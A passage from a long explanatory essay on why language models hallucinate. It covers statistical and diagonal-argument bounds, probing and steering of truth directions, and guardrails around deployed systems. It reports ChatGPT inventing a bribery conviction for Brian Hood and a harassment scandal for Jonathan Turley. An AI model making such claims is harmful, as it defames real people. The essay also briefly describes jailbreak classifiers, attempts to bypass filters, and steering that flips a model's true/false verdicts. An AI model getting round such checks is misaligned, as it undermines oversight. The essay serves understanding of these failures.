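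Counting letters follows a simple rule, so errors in it must have a different explanation. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so most of the letters are not separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, V3's error came from a poor method rather than a missing fact.

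The same problem is easy to prove in older n-gram models. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability after both. If the two sentences are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only choices, half the model's completions will be wrong, however much text it trains on.

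### A program that escapes the limit

A program could hold a table of questions and answers, use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and output "I don't know" for everything else. If its table were correct, it would never make a false statement. OpenAI uses this example to argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". The program does not contradict the theorem, because it abstains far more often than the writers of ordinary text do, which makes its δ large.

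But it can't do most of what people want from a chatbot. Other theorists have found a similar trade-off. According to OpenAI's summary of work by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and others, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

A calibrated model may still have the information it needs to abstain. If 1% of the prompts in the training text are answered with "I don't know", the ideal model would give that answer a probability of 1% for an unseen name, and each date about 0.27%. Sampling would produce a date 99 times in 100, even though "I don't know" is the most probable single answer. A developer who always took the most probable complete answer would get the right date for memorised names and an abstention for the others. This is harder with real models, because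 they write answers token by token and people can admit ignorance in many different words. Kalai and colleagues also argue that common benchmarks discourage abstention by scoring it as a wrong answer.

### What counts as true in the proof

The singleton bound extends a 2024 framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the corpus can produce. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework has "no semantic notion of truth". For a model trained on Wikipedia, the framework counts any true statement missing from Wikipedia as a hallucination and any mistake in Wikipedia as a fact.

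The later version partly avoids this objection, since V can include true statements that nobody has written down. It still assumes that the source never makes a mistake, and Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real corpora to produce higher error rates. But the mathematics would be the same for an encyclopedia of a fantasy world whose minor characters have arbitrary birthdays, because the theorem measures how much a finite corpus leaves out. It also covers every training method, so telling the learner that its corpus is entirely true would not lower the limit. That makes it a different criticism from the two-worlds argument, which concerns facts that leave no trace in the corpus.

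The 2024 framework also assumes that all statements missing from the corpus are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for facts a reader could work out from the text. For example, a corpus might give Darwin's date of birth and the publication date of *The Origin of Species* without stating that he was 50 when it appeared, but a model that could subtract would be able to work out his age without guessing.

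Das and Srivastava ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as giving some probability to statements not in the training data. A model that never innovates cannot hallucinate in this framework, since everything in the corpus counts as true. A model that does innovate will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not. One of the 2024 bounds became uninformative once the corpus was large enough, so more data alone might still have solved the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not depend on the size of the corpus, so more data does not help a model that keeps innovating. This result does not apply to the table-and-calculator program either, at least if its sums count as looking things up.

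### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion by a different route. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all language models, counting each stage of a model's training separately, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
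2. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to each input sᵢ as some text other than the one hᵢ outputs.

Every model on the list then gets at least one input wrong. In a second version, the correct answer to sᵢ differs from the outputs of all the models up to hᵢ, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is valid but has little bearing on ordinary questions. It defines the correct answer to input 7 as something other than model 7's answer, so if model 7 answers "Canberra", that answer is wrong by definition. No model can therefore match every function a computer could calculate, but a model need not be wrong about the capital of Australia. The theorem also gives no error rate. A model could fail on infinitely many inputs without any user noticing, if those inputs were all too long for anyone to enter. *Hallucinations are inevitable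 but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply in its title.

The definition of an error matters even more. Xu and colleagues allow one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" is wrong unless it happens to be that output. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the more concrete example of a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model generates breaks the condition. The paper also counts silence or refusal as failure, but a refusal fails the task without stating anything false.

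Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call hallucination-free models "mathematically impossible". Part of their case is a diagonal argument like the one above, but their proof that every model makes infinitely many errors contains a mistake. The proof chooses which model to contradict at step k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one error for each model. The construction by Xu and colleagues does not have this problem.

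Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. But a system could run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would often be unhelpful but never wrong. Mohsin and colleagues are right that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", but a system can be incomplete without making anything up.

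The statistical result is more informative about chatbots because it covers questions people actually ask and quantifies the errors. But it is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests, since a model can avoid the errors by abstaining.

### Testing the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on models simple enough to control completely. They built bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, using film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated, so that the share of facts appearing only once (the singleton rate) ranged from 0% to 100%. Across that range, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The singleton rate alone would predict twice that increase, but the bound subtracts miscalibration,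 which also rose.

The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated some models. Counting about 6% of the records one extra time halved the false output in some cases, because the models became more likely to repeat combinations they had already seen.

Neural networks gave more mixed results. Miao and Kearns trained two T5 and two GPT-2 models, both older designs, on 10,000 invented biographies. For the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut false output by about 40%. The same treatment made both GPT-2 models worse, but they improved by 8–10% when the repeats came at the start. Repeating at both stages didn't help any of the models. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, so the 8–10% figure is probably a better guide for them. Miao and Kearns warn that a model could start mentioning the repeated facts where they don't belong.

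These experiments support the predicted direction, but they do not test the size of the bound on a real corpus. That would require counting how often each fact appears, in all its different wordings, across trillions of tokens.

### How often a fact has to appear

The ideal model in the proof retains a fact after a single occurrence, but real networks often fail on facts that appear many times. Kalai and colleagues give the example of references to books and articles. Relatively few of these should appear only once, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other authors cite them. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

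Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured this by asking 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of scholarly works and others fewer than 50. An automated system checked the title, authors, year and other details of 8,913 references and gave each a score. For 16 models of known size, the scores followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

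where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Researchers fit α, β and γ to the data. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in the scores. In straight-line fits, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 within Meta's Llama family, while ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08 across all the families.

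Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference. A network has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap, and recalling one picks up noise from the rest. Repeating a fact strengthens its signal, and adding parameters reduces the noise. They acknowledge that the data fit this account but don't rule out others. They also counted works on a topic rather than mentions of a particular paper, so the count doesn't show how many mentions a paper needs.

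There may be no fixed number of encounters after which a model reliably knows a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats learning as a curve over the number of encounters, because a model can answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a billion-parameter model recalled frequent facts better, but that frequency alone did not determine what it learned and forgot. When a fact first appeared in training may also have mattered.

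Wording also matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the model Pythia-12B and found that accuracy rose with how often the subject of a question appeared in the training data, and also with how often the particular name used in the question appeared. The singleton bound assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when there are several ways, and this finding is consistent with that.

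### Errors about facts the model has learned

A model that gives a wrong answer about a rare fact may still have stored that fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the direction, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

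GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without writing out any reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between rare and popular facts was mostly a matter of recall:

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Increasing model size helped mainly with storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from one billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that were neither stored nor known from 85% to 23%. Calderon and colleagues note that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. A model may well never store a birthday that appears in a single obituary, and it cannot store one that nobody published. Their results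 therefore add a source of error but do not remove the one in the theorem.

A model may fail to use a fact in its answer even when it can recall it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, adds one detail that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it describes. They tested models from four companies at two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the prompt named the two scientists without their profiles, and were at most 3.4% when it included both profiles.

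They also asked about the two deciding facts separately. Among the wrong answers, the model had both facts right in 36–80% of cases, depending on the model, and both wrong in at most 5.5%. The singleton bound does not cover errors made with both facts right, because the model had the information it needed.

Hu and colleagues propose that associations common in the training text override the deciding detail. They did not measure how common the associations were, and a simple version of the idea failed, because models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Their second set of questions needs no specialist knowledge. A question of this type asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday questions with this kind of trap, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for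 DeepSeek's chat model. Gemini had helped to write the scientist questions but not these.

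## Do models come to represent truth anyway?

The training loss does not measure whether a model can tell true statements from false ones. Even so, researchers who look inside trained models can often separate the two. Their results are the strongest evidence that text prediction can lead to some representation of truth.

Three claims about whether models represent truth are easily confused. The first is that an observer can decode a statement's truth from the model's internal activity. The second is that the model uses this information in its later computation. The third, and most demanding, is that the information governs the model's output. Successful decoding does not establish the second or third claim, just as an observer can tell the time from a tree's shadow although the tree makes no use of it.

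### Probes and truth directions

For every token it reads, a network produces a list of numbers at each of its layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, each list holds 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually take the list at the end of a statement, h, and train a probe to predict from it whether the statement is true. The most common kind of probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, h is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and w is a direction in that space. If true statements lie further along w than false ones, w is a truth direction. Training the probe does not change the model.

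Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a more flexible classifier. They reported that the model's internal activity can reveal whether a statement is true, both for statements they gave the model and for statements it generated.

Classifiers like this need examples that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to do without the labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question both "Yes" and "No" and looks for a direction along which the two versions get opposite verdicts. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives to the two versions, training minimises

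(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that gives both versions 50%. Truth fits this pattern, but so does any other property that exactly one of the two answers has, such as being the answer most people would give.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote statements so simple that the models were very likely to have the facts. Some placed a city in a country, others translated a Spanish word or compared two numbers, and further sets negated the city and translation statements with "not". To find a direction, they subtracted the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones:

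θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

They also plotted the activity of LLaMA-2 models along the two dimensions in which it varied most. True and false statements formed separate groups within each simple set, although the prompt did not mention truth.

A probe might have been detecting how probable a sentence was rather than whether it was true. For the plain city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave to the sentence. For the negated city statements, the correlation was −0.63. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", for example, is France, which makes the sentence false. A measure of probability would therefore sort plain and negated statements in opposite ways. In the later layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, however, true and false statements separated in the same direction for both sets.

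### Negation, counting and arithmetic

In earlier layers of the same model, true and false statements separated in one direction in the plain set and in the opposite direction in the negated set. A probe trained only on plain statements can therefore fail badly on negated ones if it relies on such a layer. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and concluded that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Classifiers trained with Azaria and Mitchell's method, for example, failed when a statement contained the word "not".

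Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that these methods would probably fail even if language models had beliefs. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the work, they reject recent arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, saying these arguments rest on a philosophical mistake.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to find where the failure on negation occurs. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored almost perfectly on new statements of that kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0.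 They had presumably learned something like whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only in statements without "not". Probes from the middle layers scored well on both kinds of statement.

Probes had more lasting trouble with counting. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, so the model's activity contained information about whether they were true. But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. In arithmetic, probes did well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but those trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

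The direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the new truth direction was almost at right angles to the old one. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in probes that detect errors in models' own answers. The probes carried over only between tasks that needed the same skill.

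These results are evidence against a single "truth" signal that works for every kind of statement, at least in smaller models. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and looked only at the last token of each prompt. Larger models may have more general directions. In Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement shared one direction.

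### How prediction can produce a truth signal

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose a reason why next-token training would create a truth direction. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can predict the second one better, which lowers its loss.

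A check on real text used 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had labelled each mention as certainly true or certainly false, and only 2.09% were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

This is only indirect support, because in labelling schemes of this type, a "false" event is one that the text presents as not having happened. The sentence "Nobody was injured" mentions a false event, the injury, but may well be true. The figures therefore show that denied events cluster in articles, not that false claims do.

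The main evidence comes from an artificial language in which every training example has four tokens: a subject and an attribute, then another subject and attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise both are chosen at random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo".

Suppose that a model has memorised the correct attributes and now has to predict the fourth token. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over all the attributes. If it checks the first pair, it can give "Tokyo" nearly 100% after "France Paris" and spread its probability evenly after "France Lima". With N possible attributes, the average loss in bits is then:

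- with the check: (1 − ρ) log₂ N
- without the check: (1 − ρ) log₂ N + H₂(ρ), when N is large

The check therefore saves

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This comes to 1 bit if half the examples are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are. The incentive to separate true from false examples therefore weakens as false ones become rarer.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer network on such data and worked out how it performs the check. When the network reaches "Japan", it combines its representations of "France" and "Paris". Training arranges these so that a memorised pair mostly cancels out, while a mismatched pair such as "France" and "Lima" leaves a larger remainder. The network then rescales the result to a fixed length, a standard step called normalisation. After a memorised pair, the result contains little besides the signal for "Tokyo", so rescaling magnifies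 that signal. After a mismatched pair, the remainder takes up much of the fixed length, and the prediction is less confident. A probe could separate true from false examples only after the rescaling.

The ability appeared late in training. At ρ = 0.99, the network memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches, but at that stage it predicted "Tokyo" even after a false pair. The truth signal emerged abruptly at around 7,500 batches. It took longer when false examples were rarer, but it still emerged when they made up one in a thousand. Without any false examples, a network that could adjust all its parameters never developed it. In this setting, at least, a perfectly accurate corpus would remove the reason to represent truth.

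In these experiments, "true" means only the attribute that appears most often with a subject in training. If a corpus named Sydney as Australia's capital more often than Canberra, the same mechanism would treat Sydney as the true answer and a page that named Canberra as unreliable. The result is compatible with the two-worlds argument because the signal comes entirely from the corpus. Unlike a table of counts, the mechanism also checks each new passage against what the network has memorised.

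The artificial language also makes the task easier than real text does. Its errors are random, so no wrong answer becomes common, whereas people tend to share the same mistakes. It has only one kind of fact, which Ravfogel and colleagues list among their simplifications. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise and think large models are unlikely to use exactly the same one.

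The predicted behaviour did appear in a real model, Llama-3-8B, when it was given sentences to complete about which language a person speaks. Putting two false sentences of the same kind in front, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable. A model would react this way if it estimated how reliable the surrounding text is, but not if it treated each sentence as a separate question.

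### Steering toward truth

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing that signal, as they did with Othello-GPT. Marks and Tegmark did this with a prompt that contained two statements marked TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and saved its activity. They then reran the Chicago prompt and swapped in the saved activity, one token and one layer at a time.

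Three groups of positions changed the model's verdict: the city's name, the last word of the statement and its full stop, and the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to output its verdict. Marks and Tegmark looked for truth directions in the second group, where activity seems to summarise the whole statement. By altering the activity along these directions, they made the model treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

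They also found that several kinds of probe classified statements about equally well, but the directions found by subtracting averages had the most effect on the model's output. A direction can therefore classify statements well without much influence on the model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe detects.

Steering applies the same idea to ordinary answers rather than verdicts on truth. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which finds a direction in the model's activity associated with factually correct answers and pushes the activity that way while the model writes. On TruthfulQA, this raised the score of Alpaca, a small chatbot based on LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Ravfogel and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B at its eleventh layer by adding three times the difference between its average activity for true and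 false statements. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

So some models use a signal that correlates with truth, and strengthening it can improve their answers. But in both steering experiments the researchers needed labelled examples to find the direction, so someone had to supply correct answers first. Steering also cannot provide a fact that the network never stored, such as a stranger's birthday.

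### Does the internal signal know better than the answer?

Some researchers say models have hidden knowledge, meaning that a model's internal activity separates right answers from wrong ones better than its output does. If much knowledge were hidden this way, reading the activity directly should be more accurate than asking the model.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues made this comparison with 12 models of 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026). They used 50 labelled questions to calculate the average difference in the models' internal activity between correct and incorrect answers, and used that difference as a direction for judging answers to other questions. For every model on each of three multiple-choice knowledge tests, the direction did worse than the best method of having the model choose a letter, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

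In 34 of the 36 comparisons, the direction did better than cloze scoring, which goes by the probability the model assigns to each option's wording. A researcher who compared the direction only with cloze scoring could easily have concluded that the models contained knowledge missing from their answers, even though they gave better answers when asked to pick a letter.

The exception was TruthfulQA, where the direction outperformed the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. One would expect this if a model represented a popular claim as false but still gave it as the answer because people often write it.

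The benchmark may explain part of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues calculated a direction from the answers alone, and it kept 96% of the accuracy. Turner and Kurzeja had shown that simple rules can often pick TruthfulQA's correct option without the question, so the direction may have exploited the same quirks of wording. But it also separated ordinary true and false statements without further training, which such quirks would not explain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that most of the advantage comes from a truth component in the answer text, and that the outputs of larger models catch up with it. The advantage had disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the largest models they tested.

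This result is a reason for caution about other studies that use the same benchmark. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also trained its probes on TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers. A simple classifier scored 0.90 using three to eight dimensions of the activity, and on GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave 89% of the accuracy achieved with the full data. But Armstrong and colleagues found that TruthfulQA directions are nearly at right angles to those from the tests of knowledge, so a probe that works on popular misconceptions may be of little use for ordinary factual errors.

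Probes that predict a model's mistakes may also be detecting something other than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling what it has learned about a subject. A wrong answer based on real associations therefore produces activity much like that of a correct one. Naming Sydney as Australia's capital would be an example, since so much text connects the two. Invented answers unconnected to anything the model has learned about the subject produce separate clusters of activity, and standard methods detect them more reliably.

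In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, activity from the model itself was no more useful than activity from a different model, probably because models mostly get the same questions right. A classifier could then succeed by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything particular to the model it is reading.

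Even a measure of difficulty could help a model decide when to abstain. *No answer needed* reports a direction that predicts, before a model writes anything, whether its answer will be correct. The signal was strongest in the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B. Some models replied "I don't know" without being told they could, and these replies correlated with the question's position along the direction.

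### Answers that models store but fail to recall

Knowledge can also be hidden when a model produces the right answer in one setting but not in another. Researchers can test for this without a probe by changing the question. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that follow the order of the original text with questions that reverse it. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions about facts it had stored, but only 74% of the reversed ones. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models had evidently stored the link between the two parts of the fact in both directions, but had difficulty producing the answer.

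Written reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap from about 9 points to 2. Reasoning helped much less with facts the models had not stored, recovering only 5–20% of them, so the models are less likely to have simply worked out the missing answers.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) traced many recall failures to the first token of the answer. They gave 16 open models the correct first token and let them continue. On English trivia questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made the answers worse.

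The correct first token could simply act as a hint. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing anything about the Olympics. Sok and colleagues therefore also gave four of the models a wrong first token that suited the type of answer and had been about as probable as the correct one. If the token were only a hint, "L" for London should work as well as "P". The models continued the correct token with more confidence in 60–67% of cases, against 50% expected by chance, so they must have held some information about the answer that did not show up in their choice of first token.

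Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined the same moment inside the models, in a paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They studied cases where eight models failed to rank the correct first token highest, and tested whether a probe could find that token in the activity of earlier layers. The probe found it in 27–31% of these failures. A control probe with scrambled labels found it in 10–15%, so some of the successes were probably luck. Ruscio and Thompson call such answers "readable" and explicitly decline to call them beliefs.

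They then raised the internal support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. This put the right token first in 83–92% of all failures, and it worked no better when the answer had been readable. When the models wrote their answers in full, only 31–38% were correct. So a model may contain a detectable trace of the right answer and respond when someone strengthens it, but still write something false a token or two later.

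Both experiments require the researchers to already know the correct answer. Sok and colleagues also tried working without it. They had Llama-3.1-8B continue from each of 36 possible first characters and kept the continuation it was most confident in. At least one continuation was correct for two thirds of the questions, but the search helped little because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong answer. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing the right start will require evidence from outside the model.

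## Filters, refusals and instructions added around a model

Developers can add checks to a finished model without retraining it, but many of these checks have no access to the facts needed to identify a false answer. The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, is a good example because its developers have publicly described its parts and outsiders have tested it.

### One question through GOV.UK Chat

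GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude models to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government services. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, asked it whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot replied that no tax would arise, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). This was misleading because the rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due.

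The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and a technical page, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describe what happens to a question like this:

1. A language model reads the question and decides whether it is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate answer. A question about a house passes.
2. A router, also a language model, sorts the question by intent. It treats greetings and requests for advice differently from questions that government guidance can answer.
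3. A search program finds passages of GOV.UK guidance that are close in meaning to the question.
4. The main model receives those passages, along with a system prompt that tells it to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance.
5. Another call to a language model checks the finished answer against numbered rules. The published examples cover personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric.

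The answer about the house broke none of those example rules. Only the third step brings in any information about tax. LITRG saw only the final answer, so an outsider can't tell whether the search missed the page on gifts or the model misread it.

The guardrails did well at stopping jailbreaks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 attempts during two pilots, all unsuccessful. People do find ways around filters, and the Government Digital Service writes that "no LLM application is completely foolproof". A chatbot that resisted every jailbreak could still give wrong answers about capital gains tax.

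### Word lists and ChatGPT's blocked names

The simplest filter compares text with a list of words and stops when it finds a match. The list contains no information about which statements are true, although someone may have chosen its words because of a known error.

In 2023 ChatGPT generated text saying that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he was the one who had alerted the authorities to the bribes (Fortune, 2023). Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT was cutting off its responses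 whenever Hood's name came up.

In late 2024 users found that several other names had the same effect. They included David Mayer, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the news anchor David Faber and the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza. ChatGPT had earlier invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and cited a newspaper article that did not exist.

Blocking a name removes true statements as well as false ones. ChatGPT could no longer produce the false claim that Hood had taken bribes or the true claim that he had exposed them. The block also covered everyone else with the same name, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Blocking names also left the model unchanged. Ars Technica found that the names caused no error in the version OpenAI offers to software developers, where the same model could presumably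 still produce the false claims.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the reason for every name. Ars Technica's reporter inferred that most were blocked because of complaints about invented facts. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called this speculation and pointed out that Zittrain had made no complaint and that Scorza had written about using European privacy law to have personal data deleted. OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer", saying one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. In a New York Times report, published in Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, Turley objected to being falsely named and then "effectively erased by the program after the error was raised".

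### Topic rules and Google's AI Overviews

A topic rule turns a system off for a whole subject or a certain kind of question. Google uses such rules for AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above some search results. People write a topic rule because they judge that answers on a subject are often wrong or risky, but the rule doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, one overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" with advice from a satirical article. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that almost nobody had asked this before and almost no serious pages covered it. The satire had also appeared on a geological software company's website. Another overview repeated a forum joke about using glue to keep cheese on pizza.

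Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and posts by ordinary users, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question. It already aimed not to show them for breaking news. Google also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million queries with an overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, not mistakes such as the wrong year for a battle, so the figure is not an error rate.

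Google removed some overviews for individual searches in January 2026, after a Guardian investigation. The overviews had given normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, which could lead sick people to think they were well. Storyboard18 lists two of the searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that the Guardian also found that slightly different wordings could still bring up an overview. The removal therefore worked for particular questions but did not reliably stop the system from giving the same misleading ranges.

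### Scripted dialogue in NeMo Guardrails

Developers can also write out parts of a conversation in advance. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, introduced a free toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA for doing this. The developer writes example messages, gives each kind of message a short label, and writes flows that specify what should happen after each label. When a user writes something, the toolkit takes three steps:

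1. It finds the developer's most similar examples and shows them to a language model, which writes a label for the new message.
2. If the label matches a flow, the flow determines the next step. If nothing matches, the language model chooses one.
3. The language model writes a reply that carries out that step.

A flow for political questions might have the bot say that it cannot answer, which requires no facts about politics. Another flow in the paper sends questions about mathematics and distances to WolframAlpha, a service that calculates answers, which gives the system a way to get them right. A script thus adds only the information about what is true that its author writes into it or connects it to, and it adds none when no flow matches.

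Writing the scripts takes work. Rebedea and colleagues tested the toolkit on 77 kinds of customer messages to a bank and found that it needed at least three examples of each kind to perform well. That comes to at least 231 example messages, in addition to any facts about the bank.

The toolkit also includes a check for invented facts. It asks the model the same question several times and then uses a language model to judge whether the answers agree. The check relies on guesses varying, as they did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. It needs no outside information, but it misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as always predicting seven years of bad luck after a broken mirror.

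In a test with 20 questions based on false premises, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, declined or gave a warning on 13 (65%) without the check and 19 (95%) with it. The test was tiny. It also counted any attempt at an answer as a failure, so it could not show how many good answers the check would have blocked.

### Written policies applied by a second model

The last step in GOV.UK Chat is a more flexible filter. A language model checks the answer against a set of numbered rules and outputs the numbers of any rules the answer breaks. An output of "3, 4" means that the answer breaks the third and fourth rules.

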